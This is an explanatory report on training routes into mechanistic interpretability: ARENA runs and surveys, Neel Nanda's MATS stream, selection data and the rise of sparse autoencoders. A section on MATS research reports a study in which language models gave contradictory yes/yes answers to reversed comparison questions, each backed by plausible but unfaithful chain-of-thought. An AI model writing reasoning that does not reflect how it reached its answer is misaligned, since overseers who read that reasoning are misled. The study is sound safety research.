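| 4.0, Sept–Oct 2024 | about 350 | 33 | 5 weeks | 1 week | 9.1 | 4 |
| 5.0, Apr–May 2025 | about 350 | 28 | 5 weeks | 1 week | 9.3 | 8, most held beforehand |
| 6.0, Sept–Oct 2025 | about 280 | 27 | 5 weeks | 1 week | 8.9 | 4 |
| 7.0, Jan–Feb 2026 | about 370 | 29 | 5 weeks | 1 week | 9.7 | none |
| 8.0, May–June 2026 | 571 | 26 | 5 weeks | 1 week | 8.8 | 6, all held beforehand |

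The last column is weak evidence of what the course achieves. Most of the eight people with positions in 2025 had them before they arrived, as ARENA acknowledged, and some were doctoral students who planned to continue. All six positions in the eighth run also predated the course. The clearest effects are smaller. Two participants in the eighth run and one in the seventh were in hiring processes that came about because they were at ARENA. Others may well have found work later, since most were still applying or planning to apply when they filled in the survey.

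The satisfaction scores are high enough to show that people liked the course, though somebody who has just spent five weeks in London with free food and housing will probably be generous. (Even these numbers aren't quite stable. ARENA first reported 8.9 for the sixth run, and the next report gave it as 8.7.)

Participants also rated their own skills before and after. In the seventh run, their confidence in finding circuits rose from 4.2 to 8.7 out of 10 in one week, according to ARENA, but nobody tested whether they could find a circuit without help. Self-ratings can also understate progress. Some people in the sixth run felt that they had rated themselves too highly at the start, before they knew how much there was to learn.

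ARENA now turns away more than 500 applicants per run, and some of them must come very close to getting in. In principle, the organisers could ask both these applicants and the participants a year later what they are working on. Comparing the answers would be far more informative than another satisfaction score.

### Less interpretability, more evaluations

In 2023 the ARENA course devoted eight of its 24 taught days to interpretability, seven to reinforcement learning, five to prerequisites and four to methods for training very large models. Participants rated the interpretability chapter highest.

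O'Rourke and McDougall nevertheless thought the course should be more balanced. They gave good reasons for teaching so much interpretability, including quick feedback and many open problems. But they also believed the field was popular with new researchers partly because courses like ARENA had produced so much teaching material for it. They had no data to support this strong claim about the effect of their own work, though it is somewhat more credible because they used it to argue for teaching the subject less.

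By its fourth run, in autumn 2024, ARENA had dropped the chapter on training large models, cut interpretability by three days to one week, and added a week on evaluations, which test what a language model can do and whether it behaves safely. It added evaluations because they had become important to AI safety and it knew of no good teaching material on them. Interpretability's share of the taught time fell from a third to a quarter. The cut was small, and people who skip the optional first week still spend a third of their taught time on interpretability.

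The timetable has stayed much the same since, but the content has changed. The interpretability week still includes induction heads and the IOI circuit. For the eighth run, ARENA expanded its material on linear probes and added *activation oracles* (language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations) and *attribution graphs*, which trace how features influence one another as the model produces an answer. McDougall also wrote a new chapter on what ARENA calls alignment science. It covers topics such as why training a model on a narrow bad behaviour can make it behave badly in general, and how to interpret models that reason at length before they answer.

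The course has moved further from interpretability than its participants wanted. In the seventh run, 15 of the 29 participants named interpretability as their favourite part and four named evaluations. In the eighth, nine of 26 chose interpretability and one chose evaluations. Almost a third of the people in the sixth run found the programme too short, and some of them asked for a second week of interpretability. But several people in the eighth run said they or others had got through only about half of the week's material, and one asked whether the course should still emphasise interpretability when the industry's priorities were changing.

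### People who never attended

About 170 people took part in the seven runs in the table. Many more have used the exercises, which are free online, but nobody has properly counted these users.

The best early figures come from O'Rourke and McDougall. A few months after the second run, more than 300 people had joined a Slack group for studying the material, and the site had received over 2,800 visitors. ML4Good, another series of AI safety bootcamps, had asked to use parts of the material, and people planning an interpretability programme in Southeast Asia had been in touch. The MATS group led by Nanda, one of the field's best-known mentors, used McDougall's exercises to learn the basics, and six of its 15 members put them among the three resources that had helped them most.

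Downloads of TransformerLens give only a rough idea of more recent use, because one person can account for many downloads. Free online notebooks start each session from a blank machine, so a student who works five evenings a week may install the library five times. Automated tests and mirror sites add to the total. In an example from *Analyzing PyPI package downloads*, about 14 percent of a month's downloads of one popular tool did not come through pip, the usual installer. If each regular user accounted for five to twenty downloads a week, the weekly figure of almost 20,000 would mean about 1,000 to 4,000 people. Many of them would be researchers rather than beginners.

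A plausible guess is that a few thousand people had tried some of the ARENA exercises by 2026, at least ten for each person who attended the course. Far fewer will have finished them. One participant in the eighth run doubted they would have learned even a tenth of the curriculum on their own. ARENA may soon have better data on how many people use the exercises, because it moved them to a new website in 2026 and plans to add user accounts and progress trackers.

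### Language models as tutors

Nanda's first guide mentions chatbots only in a remark about plotting software, which gives ChatGPT's skill with one package as a reason to prefer it. By September 2025 he thought anyone learning the field without regular help from a language model was probably missing out. He argued that beginners benefit most, because the models often outperform novices but struggle to outperform experts.

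He advises learners to give the model the paper they are reading, or the source code of the library they are using, instead of relying on what it learned in training. They should also explain each technique to it in their own words and ask what they got wrong. Because chatbots tend to flatter, he recommends pretending that the explanation came from somebody else and asking for help criticising it.

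Nanda noticed a striking improvement in the people he supervised from one half-year to the next, and attributed much of it to better language models. He is well placed to judge, but applicants may also have become stronger, and he had more practice as a supervisor.

ARENA's surveys allow a rough check. Since 2024 the organisers have asked participants how long each week's material would have taken them to learn alone. If language models had become much better tutors, the estimates should have fallen. The averages, in weeks, were:

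| Run | Fundamentals | Interpretability | Reinforcement learning | Evaluations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4.0 (2024) | 2.3 | 3.7 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| 5.0 (2025) | 2.2 | 3.1 | 2.7 | 1.3 |
| 6.0 (2025) | 2.5 | 3.5 | 3.3 | 1.5 |
| 7.0 (early 2026) | 1.6 | 3.2 | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| 8.0 (mid-2026) | 2.6 | 2.4 | 3.3 | 1.3 |

The estimate for interpretability fell sharply in the last run, but those for fundamentals and reinforcement learning rose. If chatbots were good tutors, they should have helped with all of these subjects, especially the fundamentals, which every chatbot handles well. The interpretability estimate may instead have fallen because people got through only half of those exercises and so had less to catch up on alone. These are guesses by 26 people about something they didn't do, so they can't rule out that language models help, but they show no sign of a general speed-up.

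The change in how people write code is easier to see. The nnsight documentation now explains how to connect the library to coding agents, AI programs that write and run software with little supervision. Smithery's *transformer lens interpretability* offers similar instructions for TransformerLens. Larson is building a tool that uses Anthropic's Claude to draft the code for supporting new models. An agent can now write most of the steering exercise in one go, so beginners can skip the part that used to teach them how a transformer works.

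ARENA still has participants build GPT-2 from scratch. One of them felt they had learned months' worth of material in a few hours that day. When ARENA asked the same group what else the course should cover, working with coding agents was among the most common requests.

The exercises, the solutions and patient explanations are now all available at home, so hardly anyone needs to come to London for the information. Even so, 571 people applied for ARENA's eighth run. One participant wrote that ARENA hadn't taught them the material much faster than they could have taught themselves, but had given them "the structure and motivation for it to actually happen".

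## Mentoring at MATS: Neel Nanda's stream and the programme around it

Most people who finish ARENA still need a research question and someone who can judge their answer. MATS, a research fellowship based in Berkeley and London, offers both. It first ran in the winter of 2021–22 and pairs newcomers with established AI safety researchers for about three months of full-time work. The people who work under one mentor or team of mentors form a *stream*. MATS used to call its participants scholars and now calls them fellows.

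Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, has mentored MATS scholars since 2022. In the winter of 2023–24 he supervised ten of the programme's 63 scholars, far more than most mentors did.

### A research project as an entrance exam

In August 2025 Nanda invited applications for his next round. Applicants had to spend about 12 hours, and at most 20, on an interpretability problem of their choice and send him a write-up of what they had learned. Time spent studying beforehand didn't count towards the limit, so newcomers could work through tutorials first.

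Nanda wanted applications that taught him something. A good one stated a hypothesis about a model, gave evidence for and against it, and explained both clearly. He strongly encouraged applicants to use language models for the code and the writing, since they would use them in research too. The general rules for the summer 2026 programme were much stricter. MATS warned that it might disqualify applicants who used a language model on any part of the application where the instructions didn't allow it.

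The selection then ran in stages:

| Stage | People | Time | What they do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Application | Anyone | 12 to 20 hours | A small research project, alone |
| Preparation | About 32 | 3 weeks, part-time, online | Reading, talks and projects of a few days |
| Sprint | The same 32 | 2 weeks, full-time, online | A larger project, in pairs |
| Research phase | About 8 | 12 weeks, in Berkeley | A paper, in pairs |

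Nanda picks the final eight mainly by their sprint projects. By then he has seen two pieces of research from each, far more than most employers or universities see before making an offer. Participants receive a stipend in every stage after the application.

The preparation weeks used to be more like a course. In the winter of 2023–24, Nanda lectured, did research live in front of the group, and had participants discuss papers such as the transformer framework by Elhage and colleagues and the IOI study. He took 30 people and kept ten, and another 14 sat in knowing they couldn't advance. By 2025, participants mostly decided for themselves how to spend the three weeks.

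Three quarters of the people who get into the online phase go no further with Nanda, and he warns applicants that some find the competition very stressful. In the summer 2025 round, five of those not selected found another MATS mentor, and Nanda helped eight to ten turn their sprint projects into papers. Jay Bailey, who made the spreadsheet of Nanda's 200 problems, went through an early version of the process in the winter of 2022–23. He wasn't selected, but he wrote that it had helped him work out whether he wanted to pursue interpretability.

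### What a mentor adds

Nanda meets each pair of scholars for an hour and a half a week and gives them some help over Slack. Each pair gets 18 hours of meetings over 12 weeks, and with four pairs, Nanda spends about six hours a week in meetings. The scholars write the code, run the experiments and draft the paper themselves.

Nanda thinks so little time can be enough because he contributes what he calls research taste, which mostly consists of judgements that take only minutes once someone has spent years learning to make them. A researcher working alone may need months to discover that a problem was a poor choice, and so gets few chances to learn from such mistakes. A mentor who has already made them can often spot the trouble in a single meeting.

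A mentor most obviously helps with choosing a problem. The mentor also improves experiments by suggesting a cleaner test or a dull explanation that the pair hasn't ruled out, like the birthdays in the steering exercise. Later, the mentor may have to tell the pair that a project isn't working and should be dropped, or that the evidence is good enough to write up. A mentor also knows the existing papers, which can save the pair from spending a month rediscovering a published result.

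Nanda adds that some scholars benefit mainly from having someone who expects progress every week. According to feedback he has received, he is good at finding holes in arguments and coming up with ideas, but he can be blunt and expects people to work independently.

Some mentors give less. In the winter of 2023–24, the median scholar at MATS had two hours a week of contact with their mentor, but one scholar described meetings of 20 to 30 minutes spent mostly on reporting progress. MATS employs research managers to fill some of the gaps. They meet most scholars weekly and help with planning, deadlines and disputes. The median scholar said they would have swapped these meetings for a grant of $1,000, and the median mentor valued them at $3,000.

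It's hard to say how much research taste anyone develops in ten weeks. Scholars in that round rated their own taste 1.35 points higher at the end than at the start, on a ten-point scale. Their self-rated knowledge of what other safety groups were doing rose more, by 1.93 points, but they could have got that from reading. A pair can also write a good paper by relying on their mentor's judgement, without developing much of their own.

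### Fifty people and thirty papers

In his recruitment notice for the 2025 round, Nanda wrote that in three years he had mentored 50 junior researchers and supervised more than 30 MATS papers, and he counted 15 papers at top conferences. He also reported that seven of his former scholars did interpretability research at frontier AI companies and two led research teams at the UK government's AI Security Institute. He was recruiting, so he had good reason to present the stream at its best. An interviewer for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours also mentioned about 50 people and seven at frontier companies when introducing Nanda as a guest, but he probably got the numbers from Nanda.

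ML Anthology's index entry for his publications, *Nanda, Neel*, lists 17 papers in the main programmes of ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three leading machine learning conferences, up to the middle of 2025. One is his own study of modular addition, and another, on a variant of the sparse autoencoder, comes mainly from his colleagues at Google DeepMind. Without these two, 15 remain, which fits his figure for conference papers, although the index doesn't mark which papers came out of MATS.

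"More than 30" is harder to confirm. Counting each study once, and including workshops and journals, the index has slightly under 30 interpretability works for the same period, and a few of those are unconnected with MATS. The rest of Nanda's count must be papers that had no venue at the time, and he did say that many were too recent to have been peer reviewed. His notice is also inconsistent about how reliably scholars publish. He writes in one place that all recent scholars have a paper at a top conference as joint first author, in another that almost all do, and in a third only that the typical scholar does. The index adequately supports the last of these claims, which is the weakest.

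MATS's *Neel Nanda* page gives a total of about 60 scholars, though a short biography on the same page still has the older figure of 50. MATS says it had trained 446 people by early 2026, and that they had co-written more than 150 papers. Nanda's stream therefore accounts for roughly an eighth of the people and perhaps a fifth of the papers.

Over four recent rounds, Nanda's scholars included nine current or recent doctoral students in machine learning, seven undergraduates, five former software engineers, two quantitative traders and a neuroscientist. Five of the eight in the summer 2025 group had done almost no interpretability before. Arthur Conmy, by contrast, had already co-written the IOI study when he joined. He now leads an applied interpretability team under Nanda at Google DeepMind. Joseph Bloom, who had maintained TransformerLens, was in the winter 2023–24 group and now heads a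 team at the AI Security Institute.

### What the scholars found out

One of the stream's best-received papers is *Do I Know This Entity?* by Javier Ferrando, Oscar Obeso and colleagues, which ICLR chose for an oral presentation in 2025. It studies hallucination, the tendency of language models to make up facts. Using sparse autoencoders, the team found signals inside models that indicate whether a model can recall facts about a person or thing. Developers might be able to catch some invented answers by checking these signals. Another paper from the stream, on how chat models refuse harmful requests, prompted follow-up projects at several frontier companies.

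More recent papers from the stream are about models that reason in writing before they answer. Developers would like to supervise these models by reading this reasoning, known as the chain of thought, but that works only if the text reflects how the model reached its answer. Earlier studies had shown that the chain of thought can mislead when a prompt pushes the model towards a particular answer. Iván Arcuschin, Jett Janiak and colleagues, including Nanda and Conmy, asked whether it can also mislead when the questions are ordinary. MATS lists their paper, *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, among its winter 2025 cohort's research.

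Their test is simple. They asked a model "Is X bigger than Y?" and, in a separate conversation, "Is Y bigger than X?" If the two things differ in size, exactly one of the answers should be yes. Some models systematically answered yes to both questions, or no to both, and gave a plausible argument each time. At least one of these arguments has to be wrong. The pattern also suggests that the model leaned towards an answer first and then wrote whatever reasoning would support it. The rates differed enormously between models:

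| Company | Cheaper model | Stronger model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | 13% (GPT-4o-mini) | 0.49% (ChatGPT-4o) |
| Anthropic | 7% (Claude Haiku 3.5) | 0.04% (Claude Sonnet 3.7, with thinking) |
| Google | 2.17% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | 0.14% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |

The rate for the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 was 0.37 percent. Each company's stronger model did much better than its cheaper one, but none was perfect. The test catches only contradictions, so it would miss a model that answered both questions correctly but gave reasons unrelated to how it reached its answers. The team had only preliminary evidence that a built-in leaning towards yes or no caused the contradictions.

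This test came from an interpretability stream, though running it doesn't require looking inside a model. By 2025, Nanda was telling scholars to start from a safety problem and use whatever method suited it, including reading a chain of thought.

A second paper from the same cohort studied the models' internals. Constantin Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues investigated what a "thinking" model, one trained to reason at length, learns that its base model hadn't already learned. They used an automatic procedure to sort the thinking models' reasoning into recognisable behaviours, so they didn't have to choose the behaviours in advance. Then they gave a base model maths problems and steered its activations to switch on the appropriate behaviour at the right moments, much as a beginner adds a happiness vector to GPT-2.

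The steered base models recovered up to 91 percent of the performance gap between base and thinking models, with no changes to their weights and with steering applied to only 12 percent of the tokens. For example, if a base model solved 50 percent of the problems and the thinking model solved 90 percent, the steered model would solve about 86 percent. The team concluded that a base model already has most of the reasoning skills and that later training mainly teaches it when to use them. The 91 percent figure is the best result among several combinations of models. Both test sets contained only maths problems, so the conclusion may not hold for other kinds of reasoning.

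### Interpretability's share of MATS

Nanda was one of several interpretability mentors. Lee Sharkey, the first author of the 2025 review of open problems, had scholars in several rounds. So did Jason Gross, whose scholars Wilson Wu, Louis Jaburi and Jacob Drori worked with him on the proofs about card-shuffling networks. MATS lists that study under its summer 2024 cohort. The same cohort included a scholar who worked with Adrià Garriga-Alonso and others on a network that plays Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle in which a wrong move can be impossible to undo. They found a plan inside the network that predicted its moves about 50 steps ahead. The network sometimes walked in circles at the start of a level, which gave it extra time to compute, and they showed that its training rewarded this.

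In the winter of 2023–24, 52 percent of the scholars' final presentations featured interpretability, and the organisers decided that this was too much. They wanted to support several approaches to AI safety in case some failed. They also worried that continuing to support one kind of research heavily could unintentionally change what the whole field worked on, since MATS had about 60 scholars at the time and estimated that there were only about 500 technical AI safety researchers in the world.

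The published figures since then measure different things, so they show a direction better than they show a trend:

| Programme | Participants | Interpretability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Winter 2023–24 | 63 | 52% of final presentations, or 44% of scholars' research |
| Summer 2024 | About 90 | 35% of scholars' research, as planned beforehand |
| Winter 2024–25 | About 80 | Share deliberately reduced |
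| Summer 2026 | 120 | 8 of 34 empirical streams, not counting Nanda's |

For the winter of 2024–25, MATS asked 12 outside advisors to rate the 87 researchers who had applied to be mentors. Filan and Kidd's *MATS mentor selection* reports that the programme accepted relatively few of the interpretability researchers and relatively many of those who worked on evaluations or on overseeing and controlling AI systems. The accepted interpretability mentors had somewhat more scholars each, so the cut to interpretability was smaller than the number of mentors suggests. MATS planned to use nearly the same process for summer 2025.

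The 2026 number comes from MATS's *Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles*, which sorts the streams that do experiments by topic. With Nanda's stream added, nine of the 35 were on interpretability, or about a quarter. Conmy also mentored that summer. He tests interpretability methods on safety problems and interviews people from Nanda's sprint whom Nanda can't take. The Alignment Research Center, a small nonprofit developing a mathematical theory of how to explain neural networks, took scholars too.

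The number of scholars working on interpretability may have grown even as their share shrank. If MATS kept to its plan for summer 2024, about 32 scholars worked on interpretability then, compared with about 28 the winter before. Applicants also showed no sign of losing interest. In 2026, 604 people applied to at least one of the eight interpretability streams. Under 7 percent of them (41 people) made a mentor's shortlist, a lower rate than in evaluations or control.

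In these streams, an applicant whose maths score was one standard deviation higher had about three times the odds of being shortlisted, other scores being equal. In control streams, programming skill mattered most. Applicants who had followed Nanda's advice to learn by running small experiments might therefore have found that several interpretability mentors were looking for strong mathematical skills.

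### Who wrote the selection analysis

The 2026 figures for streams and applicants come from a set of 31 short studies of how the programme chooses people (MATS, 2026). The set is unsigned and sits on a general web-hosting service instead of the programme's own site, but it is almost certainly an internal document, apparently produced by MATS for its own planning. The studies draw on application scores, references and mentors' private ratings, which outsiders couldn't have. MATS's *Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?* also mentions that "Sanyu" rescored the applications from earlier cohorts, and a programme manager of that name runs the application process, according to MATS's *Sanyu Rajakumar* page.

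It still needs careful reading. Remarks about bugs "saved to project memory" suggest that an AI agent did much of the writing, and the text sometimes disagrees with its own tables, which are the safer guide. For instance, the study of streams describes control mentors as strongly put off by maths skill, but its table has a small positive number.

### What alumni think helped them

In 2024 MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, which had ended by summer 2023. It got 72 replies, a response rate of 46 percent. Of those who replied, 49 percent had a job or internship in AI alignment or control, and another 29 percent did alignment research independently. The proportions among all alumni are probably lower, because people who have left the field have less reason to reply.

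Of the alumni surveyed about how MATS had helped them get through rounds of job interviews, 49 percent named better research or technical skills, and 38 percent named career capital, meaning things on a CV that employers recognise. Only 8 percent thought MATS had made no difference to these applications. On the programme in general, 82 percent called their fellow scholars the most valuable part or a significant one, compared with 72 percent for mentorship. Alumni whose mentors had little time or experience got less out of the mentorship.

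A later survey seems at first to tell a different story. In the third quarter of 2025, 123 alumni replied, and the selection analysis reports that they mostly credited contacts and credentials, with skills mentioned less often. The table that MATS prints above this conclusion has skills in first place:

| What alumni credited | Mentions |
| --- | --- |
| Better research or technical skills | 32 |
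| A stronger CV | 30 |
| Professional connections | 24 |
| A reference from the mentor | 21 |
| Individual support from MATS staff | 13 |
| Other | 6 |

The summary makes sense only if one adds the mentions of the CV, the connections and the reference, which total 75. But one person may have named all three, so this doesn't mean that 75 people put contacts and credentials ahead of skills. The two surveys are quite similar. Skills lead in both, with a stronger CV not far behind, and the newer survey only divides the social benefits into more categories.

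Alumni also can't easily separate these benefits. A scholar who writes a good paper with a well-known mentor learns something and gets a paper for their CV and a reference in the same three months. An employer may value the paper mainly as evidence that the scholar was already good before the programme.

### Chosen or taught

MATS has become very hard to get into. It accepted a third of applicants in summer 2022, its first round with open applications, and about 4 percent in summer 2025. MATS's *Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)* reports 878 applicants for winter 2024–25 and 2,210 for summer 2026. Because the programme is so selective, it would probably have successful alumni even if its training had no effect.

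Some MATS scholars would have done similar work without the programme. When MATS asked the 2023–24 group what they would otherwise have done that winter, 24 percent said independent alignment research without a mentor, and 13 percent said alignment research with one. Another 21 percent said they would have worked at a technology company on something other than alignment.

The best data on this question come from MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, which compares what the programme knew about people when they applied with the ratings their mentors later gave them. The application accounted for 8, 34 and 26 percent of the variation in ratings in three successive cohorts. At first glance, this looks like evidence against selection, since most of the variation must come from something else, such as the project or the mentor.

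But these numbers cover only people who were admitted. The application may separate them from rejected applicants very well and still fail to rank them, just as height matters in basketball but is a poor guide to which professionals are best, because all of them are tall. The ratings are also crude. Mentors scored several qualities separately, but most of the scores rose and fell together, as if each mentor had formed one general impression.

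Applicants who did well on a programming test were much more likely to be admitted, but in three consecutive cohorts their scores were almost unrelated to mentors' later ratings of them. The analysis recommends giving the test less weight or dropping it.

Past publications are a better guide. MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?* used applications to predict which scholars would later publish. Given one scholar who did and one who didn't, its model would pick the right one about three times out of four. In the two most recent cohorts, the strongest predictor was earlier publications. The samples were small, and the model was tested on the same people it was fitted to, so it would do worse on new ones. Still, people who had published before tended to publish again, so their later publications can't be credited entirely to MATS.

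Nanda judges people by research they do for him and gives less weight to credentials. In 2026, 23 of his trainees also went through the central MATS process, in which language models score each applicant's record. Research skills count for 50 percent of the score, technical skills for 35 percent and soft skills for 15 percent. MATS's *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* reports that 14 of the 23 scored below the passing mark. Mentors shortlisted eight of those 14 (57 percent) and five of the nine who passed (56 percent).

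So the central score didn't help predict which of these trainees a mentor would want. Nanda may have found good people whom the score didn't identify, or the trainees may have improved during his online phase in ways that an application form couldn't show. Nanda may also have shortlisted most of the eight himself, in which case the result shows only that his judgement differed from the central score. The data can't distinguish between these explanations, and 14 people is a tiny sample.

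The five beginners in Nanda's summer 2025 group are the best evidence that the teaching made a difference. They can't have known much about the field when they started, yet by the middle of the programme some had helped explain why training a model to write insecure code can make it behave badly in general. But they had also passed a long research task and a two-week sprint, which favour people who learn unusually fast. The eight to ten papers by people Nanda did not select also indicate that much of the ability to write a paper was there before the 12-week research phase, although he had given these people some help too.

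On balance, selection probably explains why the scholars could do research so soon, and mentoring explains more about which papers they wrote and how quickly. Alumni of the early programmes seem to agree. In the 2024 survey, 78 percent said their publication possibly or probably wouldn't have happened without MATS, while only 8 percent thought MATS had made it much better.

Every round has applicants whom the mentors can hardly tell apart. MATS could learn more by drawing lots among them and, two years later, comparing those admitted with those turned away. Filling even 20 of the 120 summer places this way would soon give a better answer than another survey. The lottery would be cheap compared with the programme. According to MATS, the programme will pay each fellow $6,400 a month in early 2027 and cover up to $16,000 a month in computing costs for technical research.

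Timing also helped. When 80,000 Hours asked Nanda how he had achieved so much by 26, he said it was "mostly luck". He had entered a tiny field just as it began to grow. In such a field, a person can become one of the most experienced researchers within a few years without being exceptionally good. His first scholars had a similar advantage, since most of the easy problems were still open when they joined him.

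## Sparse autoencoders: a result that drew people in

People also join a field because of exciting results. In mechanistic interpretability, the clearest example is the sparse autoencoder, a method for separating features that overlap in superposition. In autumn 2023, two teams showed within three weeks of each other that it worked on language models, and it was probably the field's most popular topic for more than a year afterwards. If a result can attract people by itself, teaching may deserve less credit for the field's growth.

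### How the method works

Researchers who believed in superposition had a practical problem. They expected a layer of 512 neurons to hold many more than 512 features, but standard methods for finding directions in data mostly return 512 at best. A sparse autoencoder gets around this with a hidden layer that can be wider than the layer it studies. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, used a simple version. It turns an activation vector x into a list of feature strengths c, then tries to rebuild x from them:

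c = max(0, Mx + b)

x̂ = Mᵀc

Each row of the matrix M is one entry in the dictionary, a direction of length one. Training adjusts M and b to minimise

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + α‖c‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is α times the sum of all the feature strengths, so every active feature increases the loss in proportion to α.

Suppose a layer has two neurons and the dictionary has three directions: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activation (1.2, 1.6) equals 1.2 times the first direction plus 1.6 times the second, which gives a sparsity penalty of 2.8α. It also equals twice the third direction, which gives a penalty of only 2α. Both rebuild the activation perfectly, so the training loss is lower when the autoencoder uses the third feature alone.

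As a side effect, the penalty tends to make the autoencoder underestimate how active its features are. For example, if a single feature has a true strength of 2 and α is 1, the loss is (2 − c)² + c, which is smallest at c = 1.5.

Anthropic's researchers had also tried to train models without superposition. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) explains why they gave up. Its example is a model with one on-off neuron and four equally common inputs, each followed by a different next word. If the neuron fires for one input, the model predicts that input's next word correctly but has to guess among three words for the others, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires for two inputs, the model always guesses between two words, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training therefore favours a neuron with two unrelated meanings, even though this model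 has no superposition.

### From invented data to a commercial model

The first result came from Conjecture, an AI safety company in London. In December 2022, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge reported an experiment on synthetic data in *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. They generated twice as many feature directions as there were dimensions, mixed a few at a time, and trained an autoencoder only on the mixtures. Somewhat to their surprise, it recovered the original directions, and it still did so almost completely when the dictionary was eight times larger than necessary.

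They then tried the method on a small language model with six layers. The results of their checks differed so much from those on the invented data that they couldn't tell whether they had found the model's features. They published anyway, as an interim report, so others could start on the problem. Sharkey later suspected they hadn't trained these autoencoders for long enough. He also regretted a tentative estimate that the model had over 100,000 features, because many readers took it too seriously.

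Nine months later, Cunningham and colleagues got much better results on Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M, two small open models. They asked GPT-4 to describe each feature from texts that activated it, then had GPT-3.5 use the description to predict the feature's activation on other texts. A feature's score was the correlation between predicted and real activations. The dictionary features scored far better than the alternatives in the early layers but hardly better in the last one. Many scores were still modest. The first five features in one dictionary scored between −0.11 and 0.57.

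The more convincing tests changed the model's activations. One feature fired on apostrophes, and removing it mainly lowered the score of "s" as the next token. On the IOI task from Redwood's study, the team could shift the model's prediction towards a different name by patching fewer dictionary features than principal components, the directions that a standard statistical method finds. But the autoencoders also lost a lot of information. When the team replaced the activations in one layer of Pythia-70M with the reconstructions, the model's perplexity rose from 25 to 40. (Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between.)

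Bricken and colleagues published their results on 4 October 2023. They used an even simpler model, a transformer with one layer and 512 neurons, but trained their autoencoders on 8 billion activations, compared with at most 50 million in the earlier paper. They focused on a dictionary of 4,096 features. One of them scored how interpretable features and neurons were, without knowing which was which. The median score was 12 out of 14 for the features and 0 for the neurons, meaning he couldn't even guess what the typical neuron represented.

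One feature responded to Arabic script. Such text made up 0.13 percent of the training tokens but 81 percent of the tokens that activated the feature, and no single neuron was equivalent to it. A second model, trained from a different random start, had a matching feature whose activations had a correlation of 0.91 with those of the first. Replacing the layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions preserved 79 percent of the layer's contribution to the model's performance, or 94.5 percent when the autoencoder had 131,072 features.

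In May 2024 Anthropic extended the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its commercial models, with dictionaries of up to 34 million features. One feature activated on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and on pictures of it. When the researchers increased its activation, the model brought up the bridge in almost every conversation.

These examples made the method famous, but an autoencoder can also produce neat features from a network that has learned nothing, because some of the patterns in text survive in the network's activations. Bricken and colleagues checked this by shuffling their model's weights, and got many features for single words and others they couldn't make sense of. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) reports that the usual quality measures are much the same for random and trained networks. A person looking closely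 may still see a difference, but automatic scores like those in the 2023 papers can't establish that a feature matters to the model's computation. The experiments that removed or amplified a feature are better evidence.

### Who was a trainee

Conjecture's staff wrote the interim report and Anthropic's wrote *Towards Monosemanticity*. The paper in between, by Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues, had a more mixed group of authors. MATS lists only Cunningham among them as a fellow, and he thanked the programme for its help. Cunningham, Aidan Ewart and Logan Riggs contributed equally to the paper and belonged to EleutherAI, an open research collective. Ewart also belonged to the Bristol AI Safety Centre. Riggs and Robert Huben had grants from funders concerned about AI risk. Lee Sharkey, by then at Apollo Research, supervised the work.

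One of the five authors was therefore a MATS trainee working under the person who had published the original result, which makes it impossible to cleanly separate the influence of the result from that of the training. Anthropic would very likely have arrived at sparse autoencoders without MATS, since its own researchers had proposed this kind of dictionary learning in 2022 and Trenton Bricken had replicated the experiment on invented data. Sharkey guessed that the interim report had sped up the research by 0.1 to 4 months.

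The timing of the response suggests that training still mattered. In the first five months, only one forum post that linked to the interim report was about the method, and it was a short update on the same project. Then, on 2 June 2023, a group preparing for MATS, a training programme, posted a replication with open code, which Conjecture had not released. By late September, before Anthropic's paper came out, seven more posts about the method had appeared. Some probably came from the same few people, so the response was small.

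### Were the scholars nine months ahead?

When Nanda advertised his MATS stream in 2025, he credited his scholars with the first paper on transcoders, nine months before Anthropic's well-known ones. A transcoder is a relative of the sparse autoencoder. An autoencoder rebuilds the activations it receives, whereas a transcoder receives the input of an MLP layer and predicts the layer's output, again through a few active features. Its loss is

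‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where TC(x) is the transcoder's prediction and z lists the feature strengths.

This makes circuits easier to trace. Each feature has one direction that it reads and another that it writes. Leaving attention aside, the direct effect of an earlier feature i on a later feature j is

zᵢ × (written direction of i · read direction of j)

The part in brackets depends only on the weights, so it is the same for every text. With ordinary autoencoders, the MLP layer sits between the two features and mixes many neurons, and a researcher has to measure the effect again for each input.

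Jacob Dunefsky and Philippe Chlenski, both of whom MATS lists as fellows, released *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* with Nanda on 17 June 2024. In their tests on GPT-2 small, transcoders were about as accurate as autoencoders with the same number of active features. They found a pattern in 29 of the 30 features they examined in one layer. Replacing every MLP layer with a transcoder at once raised the model's loss from 3.59 to 4.23, so the transcoders were far from perfect substitutes.

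Anthropic's two papers on tracing circuits with transcoders appeared on 27 March 2025, so the nine months are right. The scholars were the first to test the idea thoroughly, which is still impressive for people in a three-month programme, but they credited the idea itself to two earlier groups, one of them at Anthropic, that had "proposed, but not explored" it.

### Why newcomers could join so quickly

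Training a sparse autoencoder was a convenient first project. Cunningham and colleagues could train one in under an hour on a single graphics card. Newcomers already had TransformerLens for collecting activations, GPT-2 small to practise on and the IOI circuit to compare with the features they found.

Soon researchers didn't need to train their own autoencoders. In early 2024 Joseph Bloom, then one of Nanda's scholars, released autoencoders for every layer of GPT-2 small, and that summer Google DeepMind released more than 400 for its open Gemma 2 models. Neuronpedia, a website for browsing features, also hosts the transcoders that Dunefsky and Chlenski trained.

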